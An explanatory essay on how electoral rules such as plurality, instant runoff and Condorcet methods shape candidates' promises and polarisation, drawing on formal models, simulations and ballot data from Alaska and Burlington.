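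Ignoring most voters matters less when an election fills several seats, because different winners can represent different groups. But in Myerson's 1993 model, the rules that can guarantee minorities representation in such elections also produce the most unequal promises. Giertz, in *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation*, argues that identical promises lead to considerably different distributions of income after the election under plurality voting than under proportional representation.

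### When transfers beat a public good

*The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2002) adds a public good to this contest, meaning something like clean air that benefits everyone. The good uses the whole budget of £100 per voter and is worth £100 × G to each voter. If G is greater than 1, providing it gives a higher total than any set of transfers. Each candidate must promise either the good or transfers.

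Suppose the good is worth £150 to each voter. A rival can win by promising slightly more than £150 to just under two thirds of the voters and nothing to the rest. If the good is worth £175, the rival can still outbid it for almost 57 per cent. Once the good is worth more than £200, twice its cost, the rival can no longer outbid it for a majority, and both candidates promise it.

When a public good is worth between one and two times its cost, a rival can beat any fixed platform, so candidates have to be unpredictable. How often they promise the good depends on whether they want to win or to get as many votes as possible.

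| Value of the good to each voter | Share a rival can outbid it for | Chance of the good if the winner takes all | Chance if candidates maximise vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £125 | Almost 80% | 50% | 25% |
| £150 | Almost 67% | 50% | 50% |
| £175 | Almost 57% | 50% | 75% |
| More than £200 | Less than 50% | 100% | 100% |

Transfers become less attractive as the public good becomes more valuable if a candidate wants as many votes as possible, whereas a candidate who only needs to win doesn't care by how much transfers beat the good. Lizzeri and Persico treat vote-share maximisation as a simplified form of proportional representation, in which parties divide the benefits of office according to their votes. They cite Persson and Tabellini, who found weak support in cross-country data from around 1990 for the related prediction that countries with majoritarian elections provide fewer public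 goods.

If the winner takes all, voters lose half of the possible gain on average. The promises are more unequal than in the contest over money alone. When the public good is worth £150, a candidate who offers transfers promises half the voters between £150 and £200 and the other half between £0 and £50. Economists would call the result efficient once the transfers have been made, because the favoured half would lose if the government switched to the public good. But all voters would prefer the public good if they didn't yet know which half they would be in.

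This problem comes from the number of votes needed to win, not from disagreement, since every voter values the good equally. In a system like the US electoral college, a candidate needs just over half the voters in just over half the districts, or about a quarter of the electorate. Transfers can then beat any good worth less than four times its cost. Lizzeri and Persico apply the same reasoning to British parliamentary elections.

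More candidates also reduce the number of votes needed to win. If n candidates all promise the public good under plurality, each expects 1/n of the votes. One of them could do better by promising transfers instead, unless the good is worth more than n times its cost. With five candidates, every £100 spent must produce more than £500 of benefit. In general, according to Myerson's lecture, all candidates promise the good when its value per pound exceeds 1 divided by Cox's threshold. Under the Borda count or approval voting, that threshold is 1/2, so more than £200 per £100 spent is enough, even with five candidates.

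*The Drawbacks of Electoral Competition* also finds that having more candidates makes politics less efficient, because promises shift towards benefits for particular groups. Voters who don't respond to promises have a similar effect. Suppose half the electorate never switches sides and divides evenly between two candidates. Either candidate can promise those voters nothing and use their share of the budget to offer nearly £400 each to just over half of the others. That offer would beat a public good worth three times its cost.

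### Promising the public good and favours together

Real candidates can promise a hospital and also offer favours to particular voters. Bierbrauer and Boyer (2014), in *Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition*, model this, and their main theorem is much more favourable to electoral competition. Two candidates each try to maximise their share of the vote by choosing how much of a good to provide, how to pay for it, and how to distribute any remaining money as favours. Voters know how much they value the good, but candidates can't observe this. If there is an equilibrium in which both candidates choose the same platform, that platform maximises surplus, which is the good's total monetary value to voters minus its cost.

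The proof builds on Myerson's result.

1. If both candidates provide the same amount of the good, they can compete only with the money left over. Each therefore spreads favours evenly between zero and twice the average.
2. Against these favours, making a platform £1 better for any voter raises the chance of winning that voter by the same amount. It doesn't matter who the voter is or whether the pound comes from the good or a favour.
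3. A candidate's share of the vote therefore rises with the total value of the platform to voters, and the best choice is the amount of the good with the highest surplus.

For example, suppose each candidate has £60 per voter left for favours and spreads them evenly between £0 and £120. One candidate considers a larger park that costs £3 per voter and is worth £4 to the average voter. Cutting favours to fund the park loses the candidate 3/120 of the vote, but the park wins 4/120, so the candidate does better by building it.

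Probabilistic voting models give a similar result, but they assume that voters respond smoothly to better offers. Here the opponent's unpredictable favours produce that response.

Lizzeri and Persico's problem can persist even when candidates can promise both a public good and targeted favours. Suppose the budget is £100 per voter, and an indivisible good costs £40 per voter and is worth £60 to each. According to the theorem, the only possible symmetric equilibrium has both candidates promising the good and spreading the remaining £60 per voter in amounts between £0 and £120. The most any voter gets is then £180. A rival can drop the good, promise £180 to about 56 per cent of the voters and win. Bierbrauer and Boyer show that with identical voters, this attack fails only if the good is worth at least twice its cost, the same threshold as before. Lizzeri and Persico also report that their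 results are robust in a 1998 version of their model in which candidates can offer both.

The theorem describes an equilibrium in which neither candidate randomises between platforms, but it doesn't guarantee that such an equilibrium exists. If none exists, candidates in any equilibrium must sometimes promise policies that don't maximise surplus. Bierbrauer and Boyer prove that one exists in an income tax model with two types of worker, provided that low-skilled workers can't produce more than the efficient amount.

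Private information can help the public good when voters value it differently. To isolate this effect, Bierbrauer and Boyer return to a choice between the good and transfers. Suppose voters' valuations are spread evenly from £0 to £100 and the good uses the whole budget of £30 per voter. The good is worth providing because its average value is £50. A candidate who could see each person's valuation would pay the less interested half just enough to give up the good, at a cost of only £12.50 per voter across the electorate. But if candidates can't see valuations, voters will claim whichever valuation brings the largest payment. Paying everyone £30 wins only the 30 per cent who value the good at less than that. Paying £60 to a random half of voters also wins 30 per cent of the electorate, because 60 per cent of that half value the good at less than £60.

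Anyone checking a real election should therefore ask how easily candidates can identify voters whom small favours would win over. Farmers, commuters and pensioners are fairly easy to identify by occupation, address or age. The argument about courting factions assumes that candidates can target such groups, so under that argument private information can't be counted on to protect benefits for everyone.

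### High surplus and unfair shares

Surplus is a total in pounds, so even when the theorem applies, it matches total utility only if a pound is worth the same to everyone. Surplus also doesn't depend on who gets the money, and candidates in the model hand out favours at random instead of giving more to people in need.

Suppose voters dislike risk, so that someone choosing a policy for their welfare would avoid random favours. Bierbrauer and Boyer's second theorem shows that if this policy gives up any surplus for a fairer distribution, it will lose to a surplus-maximising policy with random favours.

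Suppose half the voters earn £5,000 and half earn £25,000. One candidate leaves earnings alone and gives each voter a random favour between £0 and £20,000. The other gives everyone £10,000 and taxes each richer voter £7,000 to pay each poorer voter £5,000, with £2,000 lost because the tax discourages work. Under the second platform, poorer voters end up with £20,000 and richer voters with £28,000. A poorer voter prefers the second platform unless the first candidate's favour is above £15,000, so it wins 75 per cent of poorer voters. A richer voter prefers it only if the favour is below £3,000, so it wins 15 per cent of richer voters. The second platform therefore loses by 55 to 45, even though it would have produced higher total utility if utility is the logarithm of income.

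For income tax, the model predicts that extra earnings will go untaxed at every income level, which Bierbrauer and Boyer acknowledge is unrealistic. They suggest that loyalty to particular politicians may explain part of the difference between this prediction and actual taxes, because it makes some groups of voters more responsive than others and so gives candidates a reason to use distorting taxes. Their result is therefore better evidence about the incentives that pure competition creates than about what governments do.

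### Efficient policies reached by wasteful means

Political competition continues after the votes are counted, as people lobby, protest, go to court or refuse to comply. *The Invisible Hand of Politics* (McMurray, 2025) models this as a tug of war. Each citizen has a favourite policy and loses utility in proportion to the square of its distance from the outcome. Citizens can pull policy towards their favourites, but the effort also reduces their utility, in proportion to its square. Each citizen therefore pulls in proportion to the remaining distance between the outcome and their favourite. In a large population, policy settles very close to the mean of everyone's favourites, which has the highest total utility before subtracting the utility lost to effort.

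The loss from voters' efforts to change a policy can be larger than the benefit. In the earlier tax example with five voters, moving from the median rate of 3 per cent to the mean of 4 per cent would cut the total loss from 55 to 50. But if the rate starts at 3 per cent, the tug of war moves it to about 3.8 per cent, and the voters lose about 50 from the policy and another 50 from their efforts. If everyone had left the rate at 3 per cent, they would have lost only 55 in total, and even the voter who wanted 10 per cent would have been better off.

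Making political action easier can increase the waste. In McMurray's model, if a given amount of effort becomes half as burdensome, everyone exerts twice as much effort. The policy barely changes, but the total burden of the contest doubles. This result depends on how opposing efforts combine. McMurray notes that in a similar model by Duggan and Gao, people exert the same effort when it becomes easier, so the waste falls.

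Unequal influence also changes the outcome. If the voter who wants 10 per cent can exert twice as much pressure for the same cost, the balance point rises from 4 to 5 per cent. McMurray therefore describes policies in autocracies as efficient only if the total gives more weight to people with more influence.

McMurray suggests that this wider struggle could correct an inefficient election result, for example by reversing some transfers that defeated a public good. But in the model, a small first effort is almost no burden, so everyone with a stake takes part. In practice, following an issue or organising a campaign takes a minimum amount of time or money. People who each lose a few pounds may stay out while those who receive large favours fight to keep them. Pressure after an election could then protect those favours.

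## Working out which voters the counting rule rewards

A promise helps a candidate only if it changes ballots in a way that affects the count. Suppose a voter ranks five candidates in the order V, W, X, Y, Z, and Y makes a promise that this voter likes. The table shows what Y gains by moving up the ballot, as long as Y is still in the race.

| Y's new place | Plurality | Instant runoff | Condorcet method |
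|---|---|---|---|
| Third, above X | Nothing | A vote once V and W are out, while X remains | One more vote against X |
| Second, above W and X | Nothing | A vote once V is out, while W or X remains | One more vote against each of W and X |
| First | A vote | A vote from the first round | One more vote against each of V, W and X |

Under instant runoff, second- and third-place rankings help candidate Y only if Y survives the early rounds, and Y can do that only with first choices and transfers from eliminated candidates. Under any rule, a vote matters only if the contest it affects is close, and a single ballot can't show how often that happens.

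### Small changes of opinion in simulated elections

Ogren simulated electorates of 72 voters to estimate how often such gains decide an election. Voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and some issues matter more than others. The voters form clusters that vary in number and size. Each simulation has four stages.

1. Sort the voters from the most opposed to a candidate to the most favourable, and divide them into 24 groups of three.
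2. Raise or lower one group's utility for that candidate by about 11 per cent of a standard deviation. With five candidates, the increase moves the candidate up by an average of 0.17 places on each ballot.
3. Count the votes again and check whether the candidate has gone from losing to winning, or the reverse.
4. Repeat this for every group and candidate in many electorates, and scale the results so that the average voter scores 1.

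In 250,000 simulated elections with five candidates, the most opposed voters scored 0.64 under a Condorcet method, 0.31 under instant runoff and almost zero under plurality. These scores are like the weights that responsive voters had in the probabilistic voting models. Suppose a concession would lower the utility of some average voters by 1 each and raise the utility of an equal number of strongly opposed voters. If the change is small, like those in the simulations, a candidate gains from making the concession under a Condorcet method when it raises each opposed voter's utility by more than about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.64). Under instant runoff, the increase has to be more than about 3.2. Any increase above 1 would raise total utility, so both rules give candidates reason to refuse some concessions that would raise it, but instant runoff does so more often.

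Even a Condorcet method weights voters unequally, because some are easier to sway than others. Voters who are nearly indifferent between the two strongest candidates usually decide elections. In these electorates, such voters tend to like both candidates slightly more than the median voter does.

Ogren also calculated how unevenly each rule spreads its rewards over all 24 groups. The score is the average distance the rewards would have to move to become equal, along a scale from the most opposed voters (0) to the most favourable (1). A rule that rewarded appeals to the more favourable half of the electorate equally, and appeals to the other half not at all, would score 0.25.

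| Rule | Three candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| Instant runoff | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| STAR | 0.080 | 0.028 |

Under STAR, voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff that uses the same ballots. With five candidates, the Condorcet method distributed rewards much as STAR did, though slightly less evenly. Its distribution also became more even as candidates were added, while those under plurality and instant runoff became less even. A crowded field lowers the number of first choices a plurality candidate needs and adds early rounds that an instant runoff candidate has to survive.

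The figure of 0.31 for instant runoff may be too high for an electorate divided along a single line. When Ogren put all the voters on one line, the score for the most opposed quarter fell below 0.1. The last two candidates then usually came from opposite sides of the centre, and neither was likely to win over voters on the far side of the other.

Strategic voting narrows the differences between rules. In another set of simulations, voters took account of polls and gave more support to candidates with a real chance. The most opposed voters then became much more valuable under plurality and instant runoff, presumably because people who give up on a hopeless favourite have to choose between candidates they like less. Under instant runoff, nearly all of this increase had occurred once 60 per cent of voters were strategic. Under the Condorcet method everyone still voted sincerely, because the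 strategy available in earlier work did not help the voters who used it.

Voters who name only their favourite make Condorcet methods more like plurality. But even when nearly half the electorate did this, the Condorcet method gave candidates more even incentives than instant runoff did with complete rankings. These results are good evidence about the direction in which each rule pushes candidates, but they don't show where candidates end up, because the simulated candidates don't respond to these incentives.

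### When ranked ballots make a campaign narrower

Buisseret and Prato let candidates respond, and found that instant runoff sometimes encourages narrower campaigns than plurality does. Their model has three groups of voters, each with its own candidate and none with a majority. A candidate can promise a broad policy worth something to everyone, or a targeted policy worth more to the candidate's own group and nothing to anyone else. The broad policy always has the higher total utility. Voters also care how far a candidate's group is from their own, for example in ideology or ethnicity, and about the candidate's popularity, which varies unpredictably during the campaign.

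Suppose 40 per cent of voters are Democrats, 35 per cent moderate Republicans and 25 per cent conservative Republicans. The broad policy is worth 0.6 to every voter, and a targeted policy is worth 1 to each member of its group. Per 100 voters, the broad policy is worth 60 in total and the moderate Republican's targeted policy is worth 35.

Under plurality, if each group votes for its own candidate, the Democrat wins with 40 per cent to the moderate's 35 and the conservative's 25. The moderate can win only by uniting the Republicans, and a broad promise is the best way to do that. Under instant runoff, the moderate wins with the same first-choice votes. The conservative is eliminated first, almost all of those ballots go to the moderate, and the moderate beats the Democrat by 60 to 40. The greater danger under this rule is that moderate voters will defect to the conservative, who would then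 have 60 per cent. A targeted promise helps the moderate keep those voters, and conservatives will rank the moderate second anyway because they dislike the Democrat so much.

The result depends on how the smallest group feels about the two larger ones.

| The smallest group is | Plurality | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|
| About equally distant from both larger groups | The largest group's candidate may target | All three can campaign broadly |
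| Much closer to the second-largest group | All three campaign broadly | The second-largest group's candidate targets |
| Much closer to the largest group | The largest group's candidate targets | The largest group's candidate targets |

The usual argument for ranked ballots applies to the first row. The largest group's candidate can win a three-way split under plurality just by keeping that group's votes. Under instant runoff, the candidate also needs second choices from the smallest group, whose voters are worth courting because they could rank either of the other two candidates second.

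Under instant runoff, two candidates may also both target their own groups, even if the groups have nothing against each other. If one candidate doesn't compete for the smallest group's second choices, the other has less need to and can concentrate on their own group. In the model, this can't happen under plurality, where only the largest group's candidate ever gains by targeting. When candidates can target any group, they may instead both neglect their own loyal voters and make special promises to the smallest group.

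A Condorcet method would change the moderate Republican's calculation. If each group ranks its own candidate first, both Republicans beat the Democrat by 60 to 40, so the election depends on the comparison between the two Republicans, which Democrats decide. A moderate who offers them nothing could lose by 65 to 35 to a conservative with a broad platform, despite having the larger base. The Condorcet method therefore rewards an appeal to the opposing faction in the same case where instant runoff discourages one.

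Turnout can make the problem worse. Buisseret and Prato, in *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting*, find that ranked ballots may increase the chance of electing a candidate who would lose to each rival in a two-candidate race. This could not happen if everyone voted and ranked every candidate, because the winner of an instant runoff always defeats the other finalist.

American evidence is mostly consistent with weak effects. The studies that Buisseret and Prato review found slightly less negative campaigning under ranked ballots and no change in candidates' ideological extremism. One found that voting became more racially polarised. Cities that adopt ranked ballots may differ from other cities in many ways, so these studies don't isolate the effect of the rule very well.

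### Where candidates settle

On a single left–right line, the median position attracts two candidates under any of these rules. Gary Cox showed in 1987 that under plurality, three or more vote-seeking candidates cannot all stay there. If one of three candidates moves slightly to the right, that candidate gets almost half the votes while the other two share the rest. Under instant runoff the same move fails, because one of the two centrists is eliminated and the other wins the final round with just over half the votes. Under a Condorcet method, the candidate who moved loses narrowly to each of the others.

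Instant runoff therefore allows all the candidates to settle at the median, but Steven Callander found in 2005 that it also has equilibria in which they are polarised. Robinette, whose work Ogren summarises, trained a neural network in 2023 to predict a candidate's chance of winning from every candidate's position. Candidates who used these predictions avoided the exact centre under instant runoff and converged on it under Condorcet methods. Avoiding the centre makes sense under instant runoff because a centrist with close rivals on both sides may get too few first choices to avoid elimination.

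Results vary more among models of electorates divided into groups. *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?* simulates candidates who adjust their positions to win more votes in ethnically divided societies, and finds that ranked ballots may reduce ideological polarisation more than plurality does in a range of settings. An earlier model by Atsusaka and Landsman had three factions, each with a moderate and an extreme party. In that model, switching from plurality to ranked ballots made a large difference only if parties sought third choices as well as first and second ones.

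Part of the disagreement with Buisseret and Prato comes from different assumptions about what candidates want. A candidate trying to increase support on the ballot will value every second choice, while one trying to win will ignore second choices that are already safe or unlikely to count. For a single office, it is usually more realistic to assume that candidates want to win, so models that reward them for vote share probably make ranked ballots look somewhat better than they are.

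Competition between two parties can also weaken by itself. Atkinson and Ganz point out in *Robust Electoral Competition* that if one party moves away from the median, perhaps to please its primary voters, a rival with policy goals can move away too and still win. They found signs of this in Congress. Between the Congress that began in 2009 and the one that began in 2023, the ideological gap between representatives grew by about a quarter relative to the gap between their districts. That is hard to reconcile with strong competition for the median voter, though it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the voting rule.

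### The threat of a new candidate

If both parties have moved away from the centre, someone else might run there. Atkinson and Ganz compare what happens under each rule when a centrist enters a race between Left and Right in a polarised electorate.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Left | Centrist | Right |
| 20% | Centrist | Left | Right |
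| 5% | Centrist | Right | Left |
| 40% | Right | Centrist | Left |

Without the centrist, Left beats Right by 55 to 45. Under plurality, the centrist takes 20 points from Left and only 5 from Right, so Right wins with 40 per cent. Most of the centrist's supporters are worse off than if the centrist had not run. Instant runoff prevents this by eliminating the centrist, who has 25 per cent, and Left wins again by 55 to 45. But Left also loses nothing by ignoring the centrist. Under a Condorcet method, the centrist beats Left by 65 to 35 and Right by 60 to 40, so Left has to move towards the centre or lose.

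A party that expects a centrist to enter and win will choose a more moderate candidate in advance, so the threat of entry can affect the election even if no centrist runs. The ballot may then have only two names on it, which makes the number of candidates a poor measure of how competitive a Condorcet election is.

A calculation shows how much each rule protects established candidates. Suppose voters' favourite positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two established candidates stand equally far from the median, on opposite sides. The table shows how far from the median they can stand under each rule before a newcomer at the median would beat them.

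| Rule | Greatest safe distance from the median |
|---|---|
| Condorcet method | 0 |
| Plurality | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 0.33 |
| Two votes per voter, with two candidates on each side | 0.40 |

Plurality and instant runoff have the same limit here because the two rivals get equal votes, so a newcomer who avoids last place also comes first. If the sides are unequal, a centrist can win more easily under instant runoff. For example, a centrist with 34 per cent loses under plurality to a rival with 36, but under instant runoff the candidate with 30 per cent drops out and the centrist gains enough of those votes to win. In 2017, Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak used this difference to argue that instant runoff sustains less polarisation than plurality. They worked with a citizen-candidate model, in which ordinary citizens with policy preferences decide whether to stand.

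Dellis and Oak reached a contrary result for rules that give each voter several votes. Letting voters support more candidates does not always help a compromise candidate. Extra votes let people support a centrist as well as their favourite, but they also let each side put up several similar candidates without splitting its support. In the last row of the table, voters on each side can give both of their votes to candidates on that side. If the established candidates stand 0.35 from the median, a centrist would win under plurality with 35 per cent. With two votes per voter, the centrist still has the support of 35 per cent, but each of the other four candidates has about 41 per cent, so the centrist loses.

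The case for entry under a Condorcet method is strong when policies lie on a single line, as long as a suitable newcomer exists and voters learn enough to rank them. It is much weaker when candidates offer bundles of concessions. In the three-project example, every platform a candidate could choose, including the one with the highest total utility, could lose to some other platform. A newcomer could therefore defeat a candidate who gave something to every faction, as well as one who gave too little.

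### Foley and Maskin's case for Condorcet methods

Foley and Maskin base their proposal on three principles, which they illustrate with this example.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25% | Purple | Red | Blue |
| 30% | Blue | Purple | Red |

Red wins under plurality and under instant runoff, which eliminates Purple. Yet Purple beats Red 55 to 45 and Blue 70 to 30 head to head, so electing Purple would respect the will of the majority. It would also be a compromise between two extremes. The remaining principle is that a contest between two serious candidates shouldn't depend on what voters think of a third. If everyone ranked Blue last, Purple would beat Red 55 to 45 under any sensible rule. The same people still prefer Purple to Red when Blue is more popular, so Red shouldn't win then either.

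The Borda count also elects Purple, with 225 points to Red's 215 and Blue's 160. But Foley and Maskin object that this method is too easy to manipulate. Red's supporters can lower Purple's total by insincerely ranking Purple last, a tactic called burying. With 100 voters, Red wins if just 11 of its 45 supporters do this.

These principles make a good case for Purple as the majority's choice. None of them requires that Purple have the highest total utility.

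### Insincere and incomplete rankings

Burying is harder under a Condorcet method, but it can work. If 26 of Red's 45 supporters move Purple below Blue, Blue beats Purple by 56 to 44. Purple still beats Red, and Red still beats Blue, so the insincere ballots create a majority cycle. The outcome then depends on the completion rule, which chooses a winner when no candidate beats all the others. Ogren's simulations used minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Red's only defeat is by 10 points, Purple's is by 12 and Blue's is by 40, so Red wins.

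Total vote runoff, a different completion rule proposed by Foley and Maskin, makes this harder. It drops the candidate with the lowest Borda score and checks again for a Condorcet winner. With 26 insincere voters, it drops Blue, and Purple beats Red. For Red to win, 33 of its 45 supporters would have to bury Purple. Under either rule, Blue's supporters could also defeat the plan if they learned of it in time, by ranking Purple first and giving Purple 55 first choices.

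Under instant runoff, voters have no reason to bury a second choice, because a ballot's lower rankings count only after the candidates ranked above them have been eliminated. Research hasn't established how much voters would bury candidates in a real Condorcet election, as Foley and Maskin note. They argue that a well-chosen completion rule can resist burying when voters' rankings mostly follow a left–right order. But rankings might not keep following that order, since a new voting rule could change who stands and what they campaign on.

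Voters who rank only one candidate may be a greater problem, because they can change the result without planning to. If 35 per cent of Blue's supporters, a typical share in competitive American elections, rank only Blue, their ballots no longer help Purple against Red. Red, the last choice of Blue's supporters, then beats Purple by 45 per cent to 44.5 and is elected as the Condorcet winner on the ballots, even though 55 per cent of voters still prefer Purple to Red.

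*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* tests how much this matters in electorates based on American survey data. It simulates 100,000 elections for each state, with candidates drawn at random from the voters. The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter, on a line 1 unit long, in four-candidate elections with polarised electorates.

| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet method | Instant runoff | Extra distance under instant runoff |
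|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks all four candidates | 0.101 | 0.142 | 40.6% |
| Voters leave out candidates far from their own views | 0.144 | 0.148 | 2.8% |
| Voters also abstain or misjudge candidates' positions | 0.173 | 0.183 | 5.8% |

The gap closes mainly because the Condorcet method does worse when voters at the extremes stop ranking the centrist, who needs their second choices. When some voters instead rank only one or two candidates at random, more of the gap remains in some states. The study does not establish which pattern is closer to real behaviour, and an extreme voter might well rank a centrist to keep out the other side.

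With all three complications, the Condorcet method was not the most moderate rule in any state. The Borda count was the most moderate in 21 states and Bucklin voting in 29. (Bucklin voting counts first choices, then adds second choices and so on until someone has a majority.) But the candidates are again fixed, so the results are little evidence of whether the threat of entry would produce a more moderate list.

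Candidates might also encourage incomplete ballots. Under a Condorcet method, a left-wing and a right-wing candidate would both lose to a popular centrist if everyone ranked all three. Each might therefore ask supporters to rank nobody else, hoping to turn the election into a two-way contest and win it. Sarah Palin made this request in Alaska's 2022 special election, which used instant runoff, but only 36 per cent of her supporters ranked her alone.

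### Little-known winners and the lack of experience

A compromise candidate may have very few first choices. Suppose 49 per cent of voters rank Left first, 49 per cent rank Right first, and everyone in both camps ranks a third candidate second. If the remaining 2 per cent rank the third candidate first, that candidate beats each rival by 51 to 49. Some of the second places may reflect real approval, but others may come from people who know nothing about the candidate except that the other side is worse. Such a candidate has reason to say as little as possible about divisive issues. The rivals have an equally good reason to attack, since they can't win without taking second places away from the compromise candidate, and their attacks may soon make the candidate better known.

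Such a winner could also struggle to be accepted. In a three-candidate race, whenever a Condorcet method and instant runoff elect different people, the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices, so many voters would see the candidate with the "fewest votes" take office. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* raises the further concern that if all the candidates move to the median, voters may be unable to tell them apart, which would lead to more incomplete ballots and more elections without a Condorcet winner.

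Government elections provide almost no evidence for checking any of this. Marquette, Michigan, used Nanson's method, a Condorcet method based on Borda scores, in the 1920s, but that case is too small and too old to show how modern parties would campaign. Evidence about Condorcet winners in public elections comes almost entirely from ballots cast under instant runoff, where candidates had less reason to seek lower rankings from their opponents' supporters and voters had no reason to bury anyone.

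## Measuring support from ballots and surveys

An instant runoff count doesn't use many of the rankings voters provide. Some election offices publish the complete ballot records, so anyone can check how the winner would have done one-on-one against each rival.

1. Count how many voters gave each possible ranking.
2. Compare the candidates one-to-one. A candidate on a voter's ballot counts as above anyone the voter left off.
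3. Find the Condorcet winner, if there is one, and see whether that candidate won the election.
4. For each pair, count the voters who ranked neither candidate, and work out whether they could have changed the result.

### Alaska's special election of August 2022

Alaska first used ranked ballots in August 2022, to fill its only seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, sorted the ballots as follows.

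| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

In a comparison between Begich and Peltola, Begich gets 87,859 votes, with 53,810 from his own supporters and 34,049 from people who ranked Palin first and him second. Peltola gets 79,451, with 75,799 first choices and 3,652 votes from Palin's supporters. The other comparisons work the same way.

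| Comparison | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Voters who ranked neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 | 23,747 |
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 | 21,272 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 | 11,290 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first choices, so the count eliminated Begich first and Peltola then beat Palin.

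The last column matters because Begich's 87,859 votes against Peltola came from only 46.6 per cent of all voters. The 21,272 people who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. Peltola would have needed about 70 per cent of them to overtake Begich, which is very unlikely because 90 per cent of the Palin supporters who did rank someone second chose Begich. Begich's lead over Palin is larger than the number of voters who ranked neither, so their preferences could not have reversed it. Peltola's win over Palin is less secure, but it would also hold if the people who ranked only Begich had divided like Begich's other supporters.

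These ballots also show that a candidate can lose an instant runoff by winning over an opponent's voters. Suppose Peltola had persuaded 6,000 of the people who ranked only Palin to rank Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would then have had the fewest first choices, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round by about 2,400 votes. This happens only if between about 5,200 and 8,400 people switch, a range too narrow for any campaign to have planned around, but winning over the same voters would never have hurt Peltola in a one-to-one comparison.

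The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, with a fourth who got less than 2 per cent. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) report in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* that this time Peltola was the Condorcet winner as well as the actual winner, and they attribute her gains mostly to higher turnout. A Condorcet winner is therefore the majority's choice only among the people who voted that day, and may change within three months.

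### Burlington's mayoral election of 2009

Burlington, Vermont, had a similar result in 2009. After the minor candidates were eliminated, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,297 first choices, the Progressive Bob Kiss had 2,982 and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss won. But voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Plurality would have elected Wright, so the three rules produce three different winners, as in the 21-voter example.

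The result is less secure than Alaska's. Kiss would have overtaken Montroll if about 73 per cent of the 1,289 people who ranked only Wright had preferred Kiss, but Wright's other supporters preferred Montroll by three to one. The city later repealed instant-runoff voting.

### Alaska's system since then

Alaska has kept its system. Voters approved it in 2020 and narrowly rejected a repeal in 2024 (Lopez 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). In November 2026 they rejected a second attempt by 54 to 46 per cent. That measure would have restored party primaries and general elections in which people choose one candidate (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Elsewhere the trend has mostly been against ranked-choice voting, and nineteen states had banned it by March 2026 (Haensch, *The Story Your Ballot Doesn’t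 Tell*).

The rankings made little difference to Alaska's main races that November. Gooding (2026) reports in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* that Peltola won a Senate seat with 50.1 per cent of first choices. The Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the governorship with 51 per cent. A candidate with a majority of first choices is always the Condorcet winner. Only the House race needed transfers, and Begich, now the incumbent, beat the independent Bill Hill by 51.35 to 48.65 per cent.

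Campaigns may be able to change how many voters rank more than one candidate. In the governor's race, leading Republicans urged supporters to rank several Republicans. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026), written for the advocacy group FairVote, reports that more than 67 per cent of voters who ranked a Republican first also ranked a second choice. Only 25 per cent of Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters did, but they had less reason to, since their candidate was a front-runner and the only Democrat.

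### How often there is a Condorcet winner, and how often that candidate loses

Alaska and Burlington are famous because such results are rare. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Elections | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, nearly all for public office | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
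| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls on any subject | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The two American exceptions were a Minneapolis council race in 2021 and an Oakland school board race in 2022. Both cycles depended on very few votes. In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In Minneapolis, one of the three margins was 15 votes.

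Online polls have a Condorcet winner much less often, partly because they are small. Those that had one averaged 33 ballots. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites research by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service. He found that 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, as did 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

The Condorcet winner also rarely loses under instant runoff. Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. Of the 181 with a Condorcet winner, only two (1.1 per cent), in Alaska and Burlington, elected someone else. This can't happen when a candidate has a majority of first choices, so including those elections would lower the rate further. IMD's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 elections of all kinds, concludes that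 instant runoff and Condorcet methods elect the same candidate in an overwhelming share of cases.

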